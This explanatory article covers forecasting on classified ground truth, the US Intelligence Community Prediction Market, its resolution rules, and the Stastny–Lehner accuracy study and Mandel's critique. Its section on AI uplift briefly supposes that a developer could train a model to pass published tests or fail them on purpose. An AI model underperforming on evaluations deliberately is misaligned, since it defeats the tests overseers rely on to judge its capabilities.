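# Forecasting on Classified Ground Truth: Intelligence Community Prediction Markets and AI Uplift Questions

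## What it means to forecast a classified fact

Forecasting on classified ground truth means putting probabilities on questions whose answers only people with security clearances can see. Ground truth is the fact that settles a question. It is usually public, like an election result or a share price, but sometimes it sits in a government file, like the number of warheads a country has built. US intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market whose administrators could use classified reports to settle questions. A June 2026 White House executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs several agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, so some facts about what those models can do may also exist only in classified form.

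### From question to score

An invented example of a forecasting question is "Will Norland and Sudmark sign a border treaty before 1 July?" Its text must specify what counts as signing, when the deadline falls and which sources count as evidence. Forecasters can submit and revise probabilities until a closing date. A resolver, the person or body with authority over the answer, then decides the resolution, which is yes, no or another listed outcome. Forecasts can be scored only after the resolution.

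Metaculus, a public forecasting website, likens these resolution criteria to a legal contract. By taking part, forecasters accept the method that will settle the question, and the site's administrators follow the written text whenever they can. When they cannot, they cancel the question without an answer and score nobody. Metaculus labels a cancelled question "Annulled" if the facts are clear but the question was badly built or one of its assumptions failed, and "Ambiguous" if the facts themselves are unclear, including when "available material is silent on the information being sought".

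Voiding is fairly common even for questions that involve no secrets. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, put the historical rate on Metaculus at about 8%. They also had an expert check 100 questions that their own AI system had written and resolved. Three should have been voided because data were missing. A US government shutdown had halted data collection for one, and the permitted sources did not publish the required figures for the others. The automated resolver caught one of these cases but wrongly resolved two of the three as yes or no. Questions about classified facts have the same problem because governments deliberately withhold the data needed to resolve them.

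A question's wording can also make it resolve contrary to what happened. *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a question about a North Korean missile launch that resolved No even though the launch took place, because the text required confirmation from the Pentagon, which never gave it. "Will North Korea launch a missile?" and "Will the Pentagon confirm a launch?" are usually close to the same question when the event is public, but their answers can differ when it is secret. Metaculus's rules distinguish between questions about what a named organisation publishes and questions about the truth that accept the organisation's word as an approximation.

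### Markets and polls

A crowd's forecast can come from a prediction market or a prediction poll. In a prediction market, participants buy and sell shares in outcomes, and the price serves as the group's probability. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a contract that pays $1 if a candidate wins. A price of $0.30 implies that the candidate has about a 30% chance. Markets that use points instead of real money can also work well. In a prediction poll, participants state probabilities directly and a formula combines them. If one person answers 40% and another 10%, a simple average gives 25%, though most serious polls give extra weight to recent forecasts or to people with good records. Metaculus is a prediction poll.

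Whether prediction markets or polls are more accurate depends partly on the formula used to combine the poll answers. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* randomly assigned more than 2,400 participants to markets or polls and had them forecast 261 events over two seasons. Market prices were more accurate than the plain average of poll answers, but less accurate than polls with better aggregation. Atanasov and colleagues later compared a different kind of market with team-based polls and found a statistical tie. Small crowds of proven forecasters were more accurate than larger, less selective crowds under both systems, and this difference was much larger than the difference between the systems.

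That result matters for secret questions, because clearance rules, and not forecasting records, decide who may answer them. The crowd is likely to be small for reasons that have nothing to do with skill. Small crowds are hard on a traditional market, the continuous double auction, where every buyer needs a willing seller. The alternative is an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade. The usual version, the logarithmic market scoring rule, sets the price of a "yes" share at

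e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

where y and n are the numbers of "yes" and "no" shares sold so far and b controls how hard the price is to move. With b at 100 and nothing sold, the price is 0.50. One trader who buys 100 "yes" shares lifts it to 0.73, and nobody has to take the other side. In an experiment with over 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, Atanasov and colleagues found this design more accurate than the double auction, especially on questions that drew little trading.

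Markets and polls both need a resolver to determine which shares a market pays and which probabilities a poll rewards.

### The Brier score and calibration

The standard measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives the Norland treaty an 80% chance and the two countries sign, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If they do not sign, it is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Some researchers, including Atanasov and colleagues, add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score and makes the worst possible score 2 instead of 1. Comparing scores across studies therefore requires checking which version each study uses.

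The squaring has a purpose. If a forecaster believes the chance of a yes is p but states q, the score they should expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term is out of their hands, and the other vanishes when q equals p. Honesty is the best strategy.

In that formula, p is the probability that the resolver will record a yes, which can differ from the probability that the event happens. A forecaster might think there is a 70% chance that a country will secretly test a weapon, and a 50% chance that a test, if it happens, will ever become public. If the resolver reads only newspapers and records a no when nothing is reported, the best forecast is 35%. If both estimates are right, then over 100 such questions about 70 tests will happen and the resolver will record about 35. A forecaster who answered 35% every time would look perfectly calibrated, while one who answered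 70% would look badly overconfident despite being right about how often tests happen.

In this example, calibration looks poor on paper. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur, so a well-calibrated forecaster's 70% forecasts come true about 70% of the time. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) distinguishes calibration from accuracy, which is how close a probability came to the actual outcome, and treats the Brier score as a measure of accuracy. A forecaster can have one without much of the other. About 30% of yes/no questions on Metaculus resolve yes, according to Bosse and colleagues, so a person who answered 30% to everything would be almost perfectly calibrated. But their Brier score would be about 0.21, barely better than if they had always answered 50%, and their forecasts wouldn't help anyone decide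 which events to worry about.

Calibration also takes many questions to measure. A single event either happens or does not, so one result is almost no evidence of whether 70% was a better forecast than 60%. Because of sampling error, it takes roughly 100 independent questions to distinguish a gap of ten percentage points from chance. A secret programme that resolves a dozen questions a year would need about eight years to reach that number.

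### Clearances, compartments and need to know

The US rules come from the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sets three levels according to the harm that officials could reasonably expect from disclosure: Confidential for damage to national security, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. A clearance makes a person eligible to see information up to a given level, but under the rule of need to know, they may see a particular secret only if their work requires it. The most sensitive intelligence is also divided into named compartments, each with its own access list, so an analyst with a Top Secret clearance may be unable to open some Top Secret files. Two cleared forecasters can therefore disagree because one has read something the other may not see, and the resolver may lack access to the file that would settle the disagreement.

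### Three places where secrecy can enter

The wording of a forecasting question, the evidence forecasters use, or the fact that settles the question can be secret. Writers often call all three cases "classified forecasting", though they create quite different problems.

A forecasting question can be secret because of its wording, even if its answer will be public. An agency might ask its staff, "Will the submarine that our source in the Norland shipyard describes as nearly finished appear in the navy's parade on 1 May?" Anyone watching the parade can settle this, but the question reveals that the agency has a source in the shipyard. Removing the clause about the source might be enough to make the question safe to publish.

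In some forecasts, only the evidence is secret. An example is "Will Sudmark hold its presidential election on schedule, by 30 June?" The question can be asked publicly and the answer will be public, but a cleared forecaster may have read an intercepted conversation in which the president talks about postponing the vote. This arrangement is the easiest to study because forecasters with and without clearances can answer the same question and have their scores compared, and studies of "classified" forecasting often cover only this case. The best-known claim in the field, that skilled amateurs outpredicted intelligence analysts with access to secrets, comes from a tournament about geopolitical events with publicly checkable outcomes. It is relevant to how much secret evidence helps in predicting public events, but doesn't establish how well anyone predicts facts that stay secret.

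Some questions have a secret settling fact, such as "Will Norland have more than 20 working nuclear warheads on 31 December?" The wording reveals nothing classified, and an uncleared person can make a sensible estimate from public material, but public reporting cannot settle the question. The closest available answer is a classified intelligence assessment, which may itself be probabilistic. This kind of question matters most here, and it changes the resolver's job because participants have to trust someone whose evidence they cannot inspect. Metaculus offers a partial precedent. For some important questions, it names a Resolution Council of one or more people with authority to decide the outcome, though forecasters on a public question can at least compare the council's decision with the news.

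Publishing the answer is a separate problem, because even a bare "yes" can be secret. Under the Obama administration's order, unauthorised disclosure does not automatically declassify anything, so officials may have no permission to confirm a fact that has been widely reported. Officials who classify information must set a date or event for its release. If they cannot settle on an earlier one, the default is ten years, which they can extend to 25. Members of the public can ask for an earlier review, and a panel of officials and experts hears appeals, as the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the National Archives body that oversees classification, describes in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*. A public tournament could easily end long before its answers are released.

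The order also says that when only a small part of a document is secret, officials should put that part in a classified addendum whenever practicable. This suggests that an agency could sometimes release a yes or no answer and withhold the evidence. But officials may also classify a compilation of individually harmless items if together they reveal something new. For example, a list of 50 resolved questions might show what an agency can see, even if each question is harmless on its own.

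### AI uplift and the reasons for withholding it

Uplift is the extra ability an AI model gives an attacker beyond what they could do without it. To measure it, researchers might give two groups of novices the same hacking task, one with ordinary internet access and the other with the internet and a model. If 10% of the first group and 25% of the second succeed (invented figures), the uplift is 15 percentage points. A model's score on a set of hacking problems does not measure uplift, because uplift also depends on what attackers could already do. A high-scoring model may add little for attackers whose existing tools do the same work, and even a model with a modest score may add a lot for people without such tools.

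Uplift can't be observed from real-world events either, because an attack that used AI doesn't show whether the attacker would have failed without it. The evidence comes mostly from tests, and whoever runs the tests holds the ground truth. The classification order covers only information that the US government owns, controls or has had produced for it, so an AI company's own results aren't classified just because they are alarming. Results from the government's own tests can be classified.

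The 2009 order was not written with AI models in mind, so a government's possible reasons for withholding these findings have to be inferred from the categories of information the order lets officials classify. Those include weapons of mass destruction, vulnerabilities of systems that bear on national security, and intelligence sources and methods. A detailed finding could guide attackers. From a report that a model gets novices past one difficult step in making a pathogen but fails at the next, an attacker would learn which model to use and where to look for other help. Findings could also expose how the testing is done. A developer could train a model to pass published tasks or to fail them on purpose, and publishing a cyber test built around an unrepaired flaw in real software would reveal the flaw. If the testers used intelligence reports to judge what attackers can already do, the results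 might help identify the sources.

These reasons are much stronger for the details than for a one-word answer, and the order forbids classifying information to prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. But a government that wants to protect its alarming findings also has some reason to withhold reassuring ones. If it published every finding of "no meaningful uplift", people could infer that any result it withheld was alarming.

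That makes silence very hard for a forecaster to interpret. Suppose a public forecasting question is whether the government will find that a certain model gives novices substantial uplift. An announcement could resolve the question as yes. Silence could mean that the tests found nothing, that they found something serious, or that nobody ran them. Metaculus warns against questions with no clear way to resolve as no, because they can realistically only resolve as yes or be voided, and forecasters who notice this will raise their probabilities regardless of what they believe about the model.

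## The US Intelligence Community Prediction Market and how it settled questions

The US Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM) opened in 2010 on the intelligence agencies' classified network, and for about a decade cleared staff used it to trade on geopolitical events. Its administrators could settle a question using news reports, classified reports or both. That makes the market the closest US precedent for forecasting a fact that stays secret.

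Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, write that the market launched with sponsorship from Analytic Integrity and Standards, an office under the Director of National Intelligence, and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies. The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments on behalf of all the agencies, took charge for a time and then handed the market back to IARPA, and funding ran out in 2020. Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, co-managed the market at one point, according to his official IARPA biography, *Dr. Seth Goldstein*. Nobody appears to have published the names of the administrators who resolved individual questions.

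By early 2018 the market had collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. Samotin and colleagues took these estimates from a January 2018 presentation, so the final totals were probably higher.

### Points instead of money

The US had tried a prediction market on geopolitical events before. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, developed the Policy Analysis Market to help government bodies share information better. Participants would invest in futures on geopolitical events, so a trader could make money from a coup or a terrorist attack. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) dates both the market's launch and its shutdown to 2003 and attributes the quick end to controversy over people betting on national security outcomes.

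The ICPM used points instead of money, which Samotin and colleagues explain as a way to avoid conflicts of interest. An analyst betting $500 on a coup would have a private reason to hold back a report until they had finished buying shares. Points remove most of that temptation, though not the wish to look right in front of colleagues. A price in points can still be read as a probability.

### How a question got its wording

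Most of what is public about the market's rules comes from researchers who tested its accuracy and published example questions in 2018. One example, with placeholder names, is whether two armed groups in the same country will have a "lethal confrontation" before 1 January 2014. The rules defined this as a clash that killed at least 100 members of the two groups combined within one week. "Before" a date meant no later than 11:59:59 p.m. US Eastern Time on the previous day. Militia members counted even if they were not citizens of the country.

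Despite this care, the resolution text omitted the question's requirement of at least ten deaths on each side. If one group had massacred 100 members of the other and lost nobody, the answer would have been no under the question's definition but yes under the resolution text.

The same text required "a major news source" to confirm the clash before the question could resolve yes. A battle known only from intercepted radio traffic would not have counted, even though everyone trading on the question had a clearance. The forecasters were in effect predicting whether journalists would find out, as with the North Korean launch that the Pentagon never confirmed.

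Officials who did not trade first reviewed the wording of the questions in the accuracy test. The researchers had drawn each question from a restricted intelligence report, and they sent the draft and the relevant passage to the government organisation that had produced the report. The reviewers there had broad policy and analysis experience and had not helped draft the questions. They could edit both the question and its resolution text, and mostly made the definitions of vague terms more precise.

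Keeping traders out of this step matters because a small change of definition can shift a lot of points. If the threshold for a lethal confrontation drops from 100 deaths to 50, everyone who holds "yes" shares gains. The reviewers were less independent in another respect, because they worked for the organisation whose report was being tested, and a convenient definition could have made its forecast look better. There is no evidence that any reviewer chose a definition for that reason. It is also unclear whether ordinary ICPM questions, which were not part of the test, went through a similar review.

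### The resolution language, clause by clause

The researchers also printed a three-sentence example of the market's general resolution language. It begins by listing BBC News, Reuters and the website of The Economist, joined by "or", so a report from any one of them is enough. It has no rule for cases where the BBC and Reuters disagree, and no distinction between a fact that an outlet has checked and a claim that it passes on. For example, "Norland has launched a missile" and "Norland's defence ministry says it has launched a missile" would both count as reporting from Reuters.

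The alternative to the news outlets is "at least two independent products or reports". Intelligence agencies call a piece of written analysis a product. The phrase doesn't say "classified", but the sentence after it mentions "multiple classified products", so administrators evidently had classified material in mind. On a plain reading, two classified products could settle a question without any news coverage.

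Much then depends on the meaning of "independent", which the language leaves undefined. Two agencies can write separate reports that both rely on the same informant. Suppose an administrator initially thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened, and each report is right 80% of the time. One report that the event happened raises the probability to 80%. A second report with its own source raises it to about 94%, because the odds go from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1. If the second report only repeats what the first one's informant said, the probability stays at 80%. To tell these cases apart, the administrator has to know where each report came from, and agencies guard that information more closely than almost anything else.

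Administrators could also use other sources "as needed", such as Wikipedia and the CIA World Factbook, a public almanac of country statistics that the CIA ended in 2026, according to The Washington Times' *CIA World Factbook*. These sources could not directly contradict what the three outlets were reporting at the time or more than one classified product.

The condition restricts only the other sources, and nothing in the language ranks the news outlets against the classified products.

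If a question caused "substantial controversy or uncertainty", the administrator could refer it to outside subject matter experts. "Outside" might mean outside the market's staff or outside the government. This matters because an expert without a clearance could not read the reports in dispute. Administrators referred none of the questions in the accuracy test. They could also void a question as invalid. The wording includes no test for deciding whether to void a question or refer it to an expert.

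### When Reuters and the classified reports disagree

An invented case shows a gap in these rules. The question is "Will Norland launch a missile that flies at least 1,000 km before 1 September?" On 20 August, Norland's defence ministry announces a flight of 1,200 km, and Reuters reports it. A week later, two US agencies using different sensors each conclude in a classified product that the missile broke up after 400 km.

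The Reuters report is enough for a yes, and the two independent products are enough for a no. The condition on other sources rules out using one as a tiebreaker. A Wikipedia article that gives the distance as 1,200 km contradicts multiple classified products, and one that gives it as 400 km contradicts Reuters, so neither is usable. The administrator has to choose between Reuters and the products, call in an expert or void the question.

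Slightly different evidence would have produced an easier decision:

| Reuters report | Classified products | Resolution under the published language |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 km flight | None | Yes |
| None | Two independent products: 1,200 km flight | Yes |
| None | One product: 1,200 km flight | Unclear. It is one short of the required two, but the administrator might accept it as an "other source" |
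| 1,200 km flight | One product: 400 km flight | Probably yes |
| 1,200 km flight | Two independent products: 400 km flight | No rule; the administrator decides |
| None | None | Presumably no, though the language has no default |

The uncertainty affects the price as well as the result. A trader who has read both products might be 95% sure that the missile fell short, but think the administrator has a 40% chance of following Reuters, a 35% chance of following the products and a 25% chance of voiding the question and refunding every trade. Because she would get her money back if the question were voided, only the other two outcomes affect what a "yes" share is worth to her, which is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.35), or about 0.53. If other traders reason the same way, the market will show a 53% chance of a successful flight when its best-informed participants put the chance at 5%.

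Secrecy may also push the administrator towards the wrong answer. Everyone in the market can see how a question is resolved. If the products belong to a compartment closed to most participants, a "no" posted a week after Reuters reported a successful flight would let thousands of people infer roughly what the products contain. Following Reuters would reveal nothing, while voiding the question would reveal a little, since participants would wonder why such a clear news report was not enough. An administrator who takes need to know seriously therefore has a reason to prefer the public version of events even when they know it is false. This is an inference from the access rules, and the published language does not address it.

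No known published account describes an ICPM question that administrators settled on classified evidence alone, or a case like Norland's, in which they had to choose between the news and classified products. The public record includes a rule that would have permitted both, but not how often administrators used it. They may have used it rarely, since the published examples concern events such as militia clashes, which journalists usually cover. But officials would also have had the most reason not to publish any questions that were settled this way.

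### Loosely worded questions

Of the 99 questions the researchers kept for their accuracy test, 28 were deliberately vague. The researchers called these questions "fuzzy" and wrote them to stay close to the language of intelligence reports. Their example is whether "elements of" one group will "seek to confront" the other group's militia. As printed, the question has no deadline, no minimum number of people and no definition of a confrontation, so either a fistfight at a checkpoint or a threatening speech might count.

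Fuzzy questions had no resolution text. The ICPM administrators decided at their own discretion whether each had a clear answer and what it was. The researchers took no part in these decisions, which at least prevented them from biasing the results of their own study.

Of the 105 questions that the researchers originally wrote, administrators found only two impossible to resolve, or about 2%, compared with a historical rate of roughly 8% on Metaculus. Both must have been precisely worded, since administrators resolved all 28 vague questions. The researchers did not publish the reasons, but one plausible explanation is that precise wording can make a question harder to resolve. If a question requires 100 deaths in a week and reports vary between 80 and 130, an honest administrator cannot settle it, but could easily confirm that a confrontation occurred.

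A low void rate can therefore make scores noisier, because the answer to a vague question depends partly on who judges it. Suppose one question in five is so vague that two sensible administrators would disagree about it, making its resolution effectively a coin toss. A forecaster who foresaw every event could do no better than forecast 50% on those questions, for a Brier score of 0.25 on each and an average of 0.05 across all questions, where 0 is perfect. Someone worse at predicting events who knew the administrator's habits could score better.

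### Who could trade

Participation was voluntary and open to government employees and contractors with a Top Secret clearance, according to Ciocca and colleagues. *Too Soon to Tell* (Mandel, 2019), which disputes the market's measured advantage over intelligence reports, says that only US government intelligence analysts could participate. The difference affects what the prices meant, because analysts have professional practice in judging evidence about foreign governments. If anyone with the right clearance could join, the market could also have included engineers, accountants and software contractors, who might forecast just as well but wouldn't represent the judgement of the agencies' analysts.

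Participants needed both a clearance and a computer on the classified network, so they could not check prices or update forecasts while commuting or from home. One interviewee told Samotin and colleagues that more people would have adopted forecasting tools if there had been a phone app, though an app would be hard to reconcile with a network designed to keep classified information off phones. Another said he had not had enough time to use the tools in his work as an analyst.

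Participants in the ICPM did not all have access to the same secret evidence, because need-to-know rules restricted access even within the classified network. The intelligence reports used in the accuracy test were so sensitive that the researchers struggled to find enough people who were allowed to read them. Yet any ICPM participant could trade on the questions taken from those reports, so presumably many of the people who set the price had never been allowed to read the report behind the question. This was not necessarily bad for accuracy, because outsiders may bring information or scepticism that the report's writers lacked.

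Trading was also thin. Participants made about 44 forecasts each on average, but several hundred traded often and the rest only occasionally. The 190,000 forecasts made from 2010 to early 2018 come to about 70 a day. If 100 questions were open at once (an invented figure), each would have received less than one forecast a day, and many questions stayed open for several months to a year. The administrators recorded every price daily, but the price on a question with little trading could have stayed the same for weeks while circumstances changed.

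An automated market maker can keep such a market working, but someone has to choose b, which sets how hard the price is to move. Under the logarithmic rule, moving a price from 0.50 to 0.90 takes about 2.2 × b shares and costs about 1.6 × b points, if each share pays one point. With b at 100, a trader needs to buy 220 shares for 161 points. With b at 20, they need 44 shares and 32 points. If b is low, one trader can easily swing the price. Raising b prevents this, but if only three people follow the question, they may not have enough points between them to move the price to the level the evidence supports. A classified market also has fewer traders than a large public one to correct a mistaken price.

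It is also unclear how seriously participants took the market. One interviewee told Samotin and colleagues that so many analysts joined partly because they enjoyed it. The analyst who had lacked time for the tools described participants as "people who were bored" and had no actual job. Participants also picked their own questions, so a specialist on the politics of the Horn of Africa might have kept to questions about Ethiopia or tried forecasting the price of the rouble. Outsiders can't tell from a market price on Ethiopia whether any of the agencies' best specialists contributed to it.

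### When the forecasters' own reports settle the question

If two classified products can settle a question, people from the same agencies may write both the forecast and the answer. In the simplest case, an analyst who has bought "yes" shares might later write one of the products that the administrator relies on. Points are a poor motive for fraud, but analysts who have made a prediction in front of their colleagues may read ambiguous evidence in its favour without meaning to cheat. The published language does not exclude products whose authors traded on the question, and an administrator might find it hard to check whether they did.

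A shared mistake would be worse, because nobody would notice it. Suppose the market gives a 90% chance to each of 100 questions about Norland's secret weapons programmes, and the administrator later resolves 90 of them as yes based on classified products. The market's recorded average Brier score is 0.09, and its calibration looks perfect. But if everyone was relying on the same bad informants and the true answer was yes on only 60, the score against the true answers would be 0.33, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

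US agencies have made a mistake of this kind. In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' most authoritative joint assessment, concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. After the 2003 invasion, US inspectors found no stockpiles. If the ICPM had existed in 2002 and included a question on whether Iraq had such weapons, the classified products of the time would have supported a yes. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories rested largely on one informant, codenamed Curveball, who turned out to be a fabricator. An administrator who counted reports without tracing their sources could easily have found two that looked independent.

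Market prices could also affect how questions were resolved. An analyst might see a high price and write a more confident report because of it, and an administrator might then use that report to resolve the question. This was probably a small problem. One person interviewed by Samotin and colleagues estimated that finished intelligence reports cited the market only 10 to 20 times during its existence, although analysts could look at a price without citing it.

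Using named news outlets to settle questions gave the market some protection, because outlets such as Reuters do not work for the agencies whose staff were trading. This protection is strongest for coups, elections and battles, and weakest for a hidden warhead or a covert research programme, where journalists may have nothing to report or may be repeating what officials told them. Administrators might then trust a classified report more than it deserves. Experiments on the "secrecy heuristic" have found that people judge information to be of higher quality when they believe it is secret. Sending the question to an expert might not help much, since anyone with the clearance to judge it would mostly be reading the same reports.

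## A test of the classified market against classified reports

In *Comparative Evaluation of the Forecast Accuracy of Analysis Reports and a Prediction Market*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared the ICPM's prices with the forecasts in 41 restricted intelligence reports and concluded that the market was more accurate. Both were researchers at MITRE, a non-profit company that works for the US government. IARPA, which had helped to launch the market, supported the research.

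The reports should have been hard to beat because each gave the consensus of analysts from several agencies who were among the top experts on its subject. Together, the reports covered more than 30 regions and were published between October 2012 and May 2014. But the analysts had written their forecasts in words, and a Brier score can only be calculated from numerical probabilities.

### Turning words into probabilities

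Stastny and Lehner could not print a real passage, so they invented one in the same style. In it, analysts have "moderate confidence" that a country will be more at risk of widespread violence, and "cannot rule out" that one group will confront another's militia. If the confrontation happens, it is unclear whether "cannot rule out" was a good forecast.

Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) had developed a way around this problem in *Using Inferred Probabilities to Measure the Accuracy of Imprecise Forecasts*. They listed the events that a document forecast and asked several readers what probability the document implied for each, regardless of what the readers believed. They used the average of these imputed probabilities as the document's forecast. People who had not seen the document then researched whether each event had happened.

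They tried the method on 14 documents containing 237 forecast events. Twelve came from Stratfor and Jane's, two private publishers of intelligence analysis, and the other two were declassified National Intelligence Estimates. The three people who read everything agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.70, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But some passages were hard for everyone. In a 2007 estimate, US analysts wrote that Turkey was "determined to eliminate" a Kurdish group's safe haven in northern Iraq. The readers put the implied chance that Turkey would do so at 70%, 50% and 30%. Of the two people who checked the facts, one decided that Turkey had eliminated it and the other that it had not.

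Lehner and colleagues advised later researchers to include some readers who knew nothing about the subject to find out how much prior knowledge affects an imputation. That is hard to do with restricted reports because most people allowed to read them work on such subjects.

### What the readers and the market did

Stastny and Lehner drafted 105 questions from the reports. They dropped two that the market's administrators could not resolve and four, all from one report, that they had distributed wrongly to the readers. Of the remaining 99, 71 were precisely worded and 28 were loosely worded.

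Five cleared readers with long experience in intelligence or policy took part. For each question they gave four probabilities, in this order:

1. their own forecast before reading the report
2. the probability that the report implied
3. the probability that the report implied in light of events since its publication
4. their own forecast again

The researchers compared each imputation with the market price on the day the reader submitted it. Readers usually replied within a month, long before most questions closed, so the test mostly concerns early prices. Prices from just before a deadline, when the outcome may already have been obvious, did little to improve the market's results.

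The market's mean absolute error was 0.302, against 0.416 for the imputations. Absolute error is the distance between forecast and outcome, so a 70% forecast of an event that happens has an error of 0.30. The gap was about the same for precise questions (0.305 against 0.412) and loosely worded ones (0.300 against 0.427). The market's forecast was closer to the outcome on 69 of the 99 questions.

Absolute error, unlike the Brier score, rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who believes an event has a 30% chance should expect an error of 0.42 if they forecast 30%, but only 0.30 if they forecast 0%. Stastny and Lehner published only the absolute errors, but they also calculated Brier scores and report that the results were substantively the same.

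### Fresher news

The market had an advantage over the reports. Each report's questions were posted 13 to 237 days after it was published, so traders knew about events that had not yet happened when the report came out.

In one of two checks, Stastny and Lehner tested whether fresh news explained the market's lead. If it did, the lead should have grown with the delay, but it shrank from 0.170 for questions posted within 35 days to 0.117 for delays of 36 to 50 days and 0.017 for longer ones, where it was too small to distinguish from chance. They took this as evidence that the forecasting method explained the lead. But the pattern is strange, because extra news shouldn't make a market less accurate. The questions with long delays probably differed in another way, perhaps by being harder, which could have hidden a real benefit from fresh news.

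Their other check used the imputations that took current events into account. These had a mean error of 0.394, which reduces the market's lead from 0.114 to 0.092. News therefore probably explains at least a fifth of the lead. The share could be larger because the imputations relied on one reader's knowledge of the news, and the researchers acknowledge that thousands of traders may together know far more than any one of them.

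### Both sources expected too much to happen

The calibration of both sources was poor. The counts below follow from the percentages that Stastny and Lehner published.

| Forecast | Market: questions | Market: events that happened | Reports: questions | Reports: events that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 33 | 1 | 19 | 4 |
| 20–40% | 35 | 4 | 29 | 1 |
| 40–60% | 10 | 3 | 22 | 2 |
| 60–80% | 15 | 4 | 24 | 8 |
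| 80–100% | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 |

Only 18 of the 99 events happened. Based on the midpoint of each probability range, the market's prices implied that about 35 would happen, and the imputations implied about 43. Events that the market gave a 60–80% chance happened roughly a quarter of the time.

Researchers often summarise calibration with an index on which 0 is perfect. The market scored 0.047 and the reports 0.097, compared with 0.018 for the unclassified and declassified documents in the 2012 study and 0.016 for numerical forecasts in Canadian intelligence reports. Stastny and Lehner had no firm explanation for these worse scores, but thought their questions were unusually hard. Precise wording may also have made the events rarer. For example, "widespread fighting" covers many situations in which fewer than 100 people die in a week. But this is unlikely to be the main cause, because the reports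 did no better on the loosely worded questions, which kept more of the original language.

So few of the events happened that a forecaster could have scored well by giving every question the same low probability. Treating every question as yes/no and using the middle of each range gives a rough Brier score of 0.14 for the market and 0.22 for the reports. Answering 18% to every question would have scored 0.15. Nobody knew that figure in advance, but answering 30%, about the share of yes/no questions on Metaculus that resolve yes, would still have scored 0.16. The market was only slightly more accurate than these constant forecasts, and the reports, as the five readers understood them, were clearly worse. The market's prices were informative on a few questions, since all six events priced above 80% happened.

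### Mandel's reanalysis

In 2019 the psychologist David Mandel argued in a commentary, *Too Soon to Tell*, that the study had not measured the accuracy of the reports. He focused on the order of the readers' tasks. Each reader committed to a personal forecast, then immediately had to ignore it and work out what a long report implied about the same question. Mandel thought it implausible that people could do this, noting that judges fail to disregard inadmissible evidence even when they know they should. In the 2012 study, by contrast, most readers gave no personal forecast, and the rest gave theirs after their imputations.

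Stastny and Lehner anticipated this objection and checked whether the readers' own views influenced their imputations. A reader's own forecast and imputation fell on the same side of the group's average imputation 61% of the time, where 50% would indicate no influence. Stastny and Lehner called this a small effect and judged that the readers had done a reasonable job of putting their own views aside.

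Across 258 pairs of forecasts, Mandel found a correlation of 0.52 between readers' own forecasts and their imputations, which is large by the usual standards. He also compared the five readers' average Brier scores and found a correlation of 0.98 between the accuracy of their own forecasts and the accuracy of their imputations. Their average scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, so the apparent quality of the agencies' best analysis depended heavily on who read it.

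The 0.98 is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on five people who answered different sets of questions. A reader given hard questions would score badly on both tasks even without any bias.

Mandel's most damaging finding was about the readers' own forecasts, which Stastny and Lehner had never compared with the market:

| Forecast | Mean absolute error (Stastny and Lehner) | Mean Brier score (Mandel) |
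|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.302 | 0.188 |
| Reader's own, before reading | 0.371 | 0.194 |
| Imputed from the report | 0.416 | 0.252 |
| Imputed, with current events | 0.394 | 0.238 |
| Reader's own, after reading | Not published | 0.150 |

On the Brier score, individual readers without the report were about as accurate as the whole market. Mandel scored each reader separately, and averaging their forecasts on each question could only have improved their score. If a few analysts can match the market, its lead over the imputations is poor evidence for the wisdom of crowds. In Mandel's view, the researchers had in effect compared the market with five analysts outside it, and had put those analysts at a disadvantage by making them guess what someone else meant.

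The market and the readers tied on the Brier score, but on absolute error the market beat the readers' first forecasts by 0.069. The Brier score is the better measure because it doesn't reward exaggerated forecasts. However, Mandel's calculation also gives more weight to questions with more readers, so his figures do not match the rough scores above. Failing to find a difference among five people also does not show that there is none.

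His figure of 0.150 for the readers' updated forecasts would put them ahead of the market, though not by a statistically significant margin. The figure needs some caution because the standard deviation he printed beside it, 0.355, is almost the largest possible for scores with that average. A standard deviation that large would mean that nearly every updated forecast was close to 0% or 100%, which seems unlikely for experienced analysts facing hard questions. One of the few updated forecasts that Stastny and Lehner describe was 25%.

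Even if the market had proved clearly more accurate, the result would have been hard to interpret. Traders chose their own questions, decided when to forecast and learned how accurate their forecasts were, while the reports' authors usually worked on assigned topics on a schedule set by others. People who dislike numbers or are bad with them could also stay out of the market. Mandel proposed giving the same questions to traders and to analysts or small teams using conventional methods. Some analysts would answer in numbers and others in the seven standard phrases US agencies use for probability, which researchers could convert to numbers by a fixed rule.

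### The reply

Lehner and Stastny (2019) answered with an analogy in *A Response to Mandel's (2019) Commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*. In their example, someone predicts Toronto's average temperature for each month of the coming year, then copies down the predictions on a weather website. The two lists will be highly correlated because summer is warmer than winter, even though copying involves no bias. Likewise, a reader's forecast and imputation should both be higher for events that are more likely.

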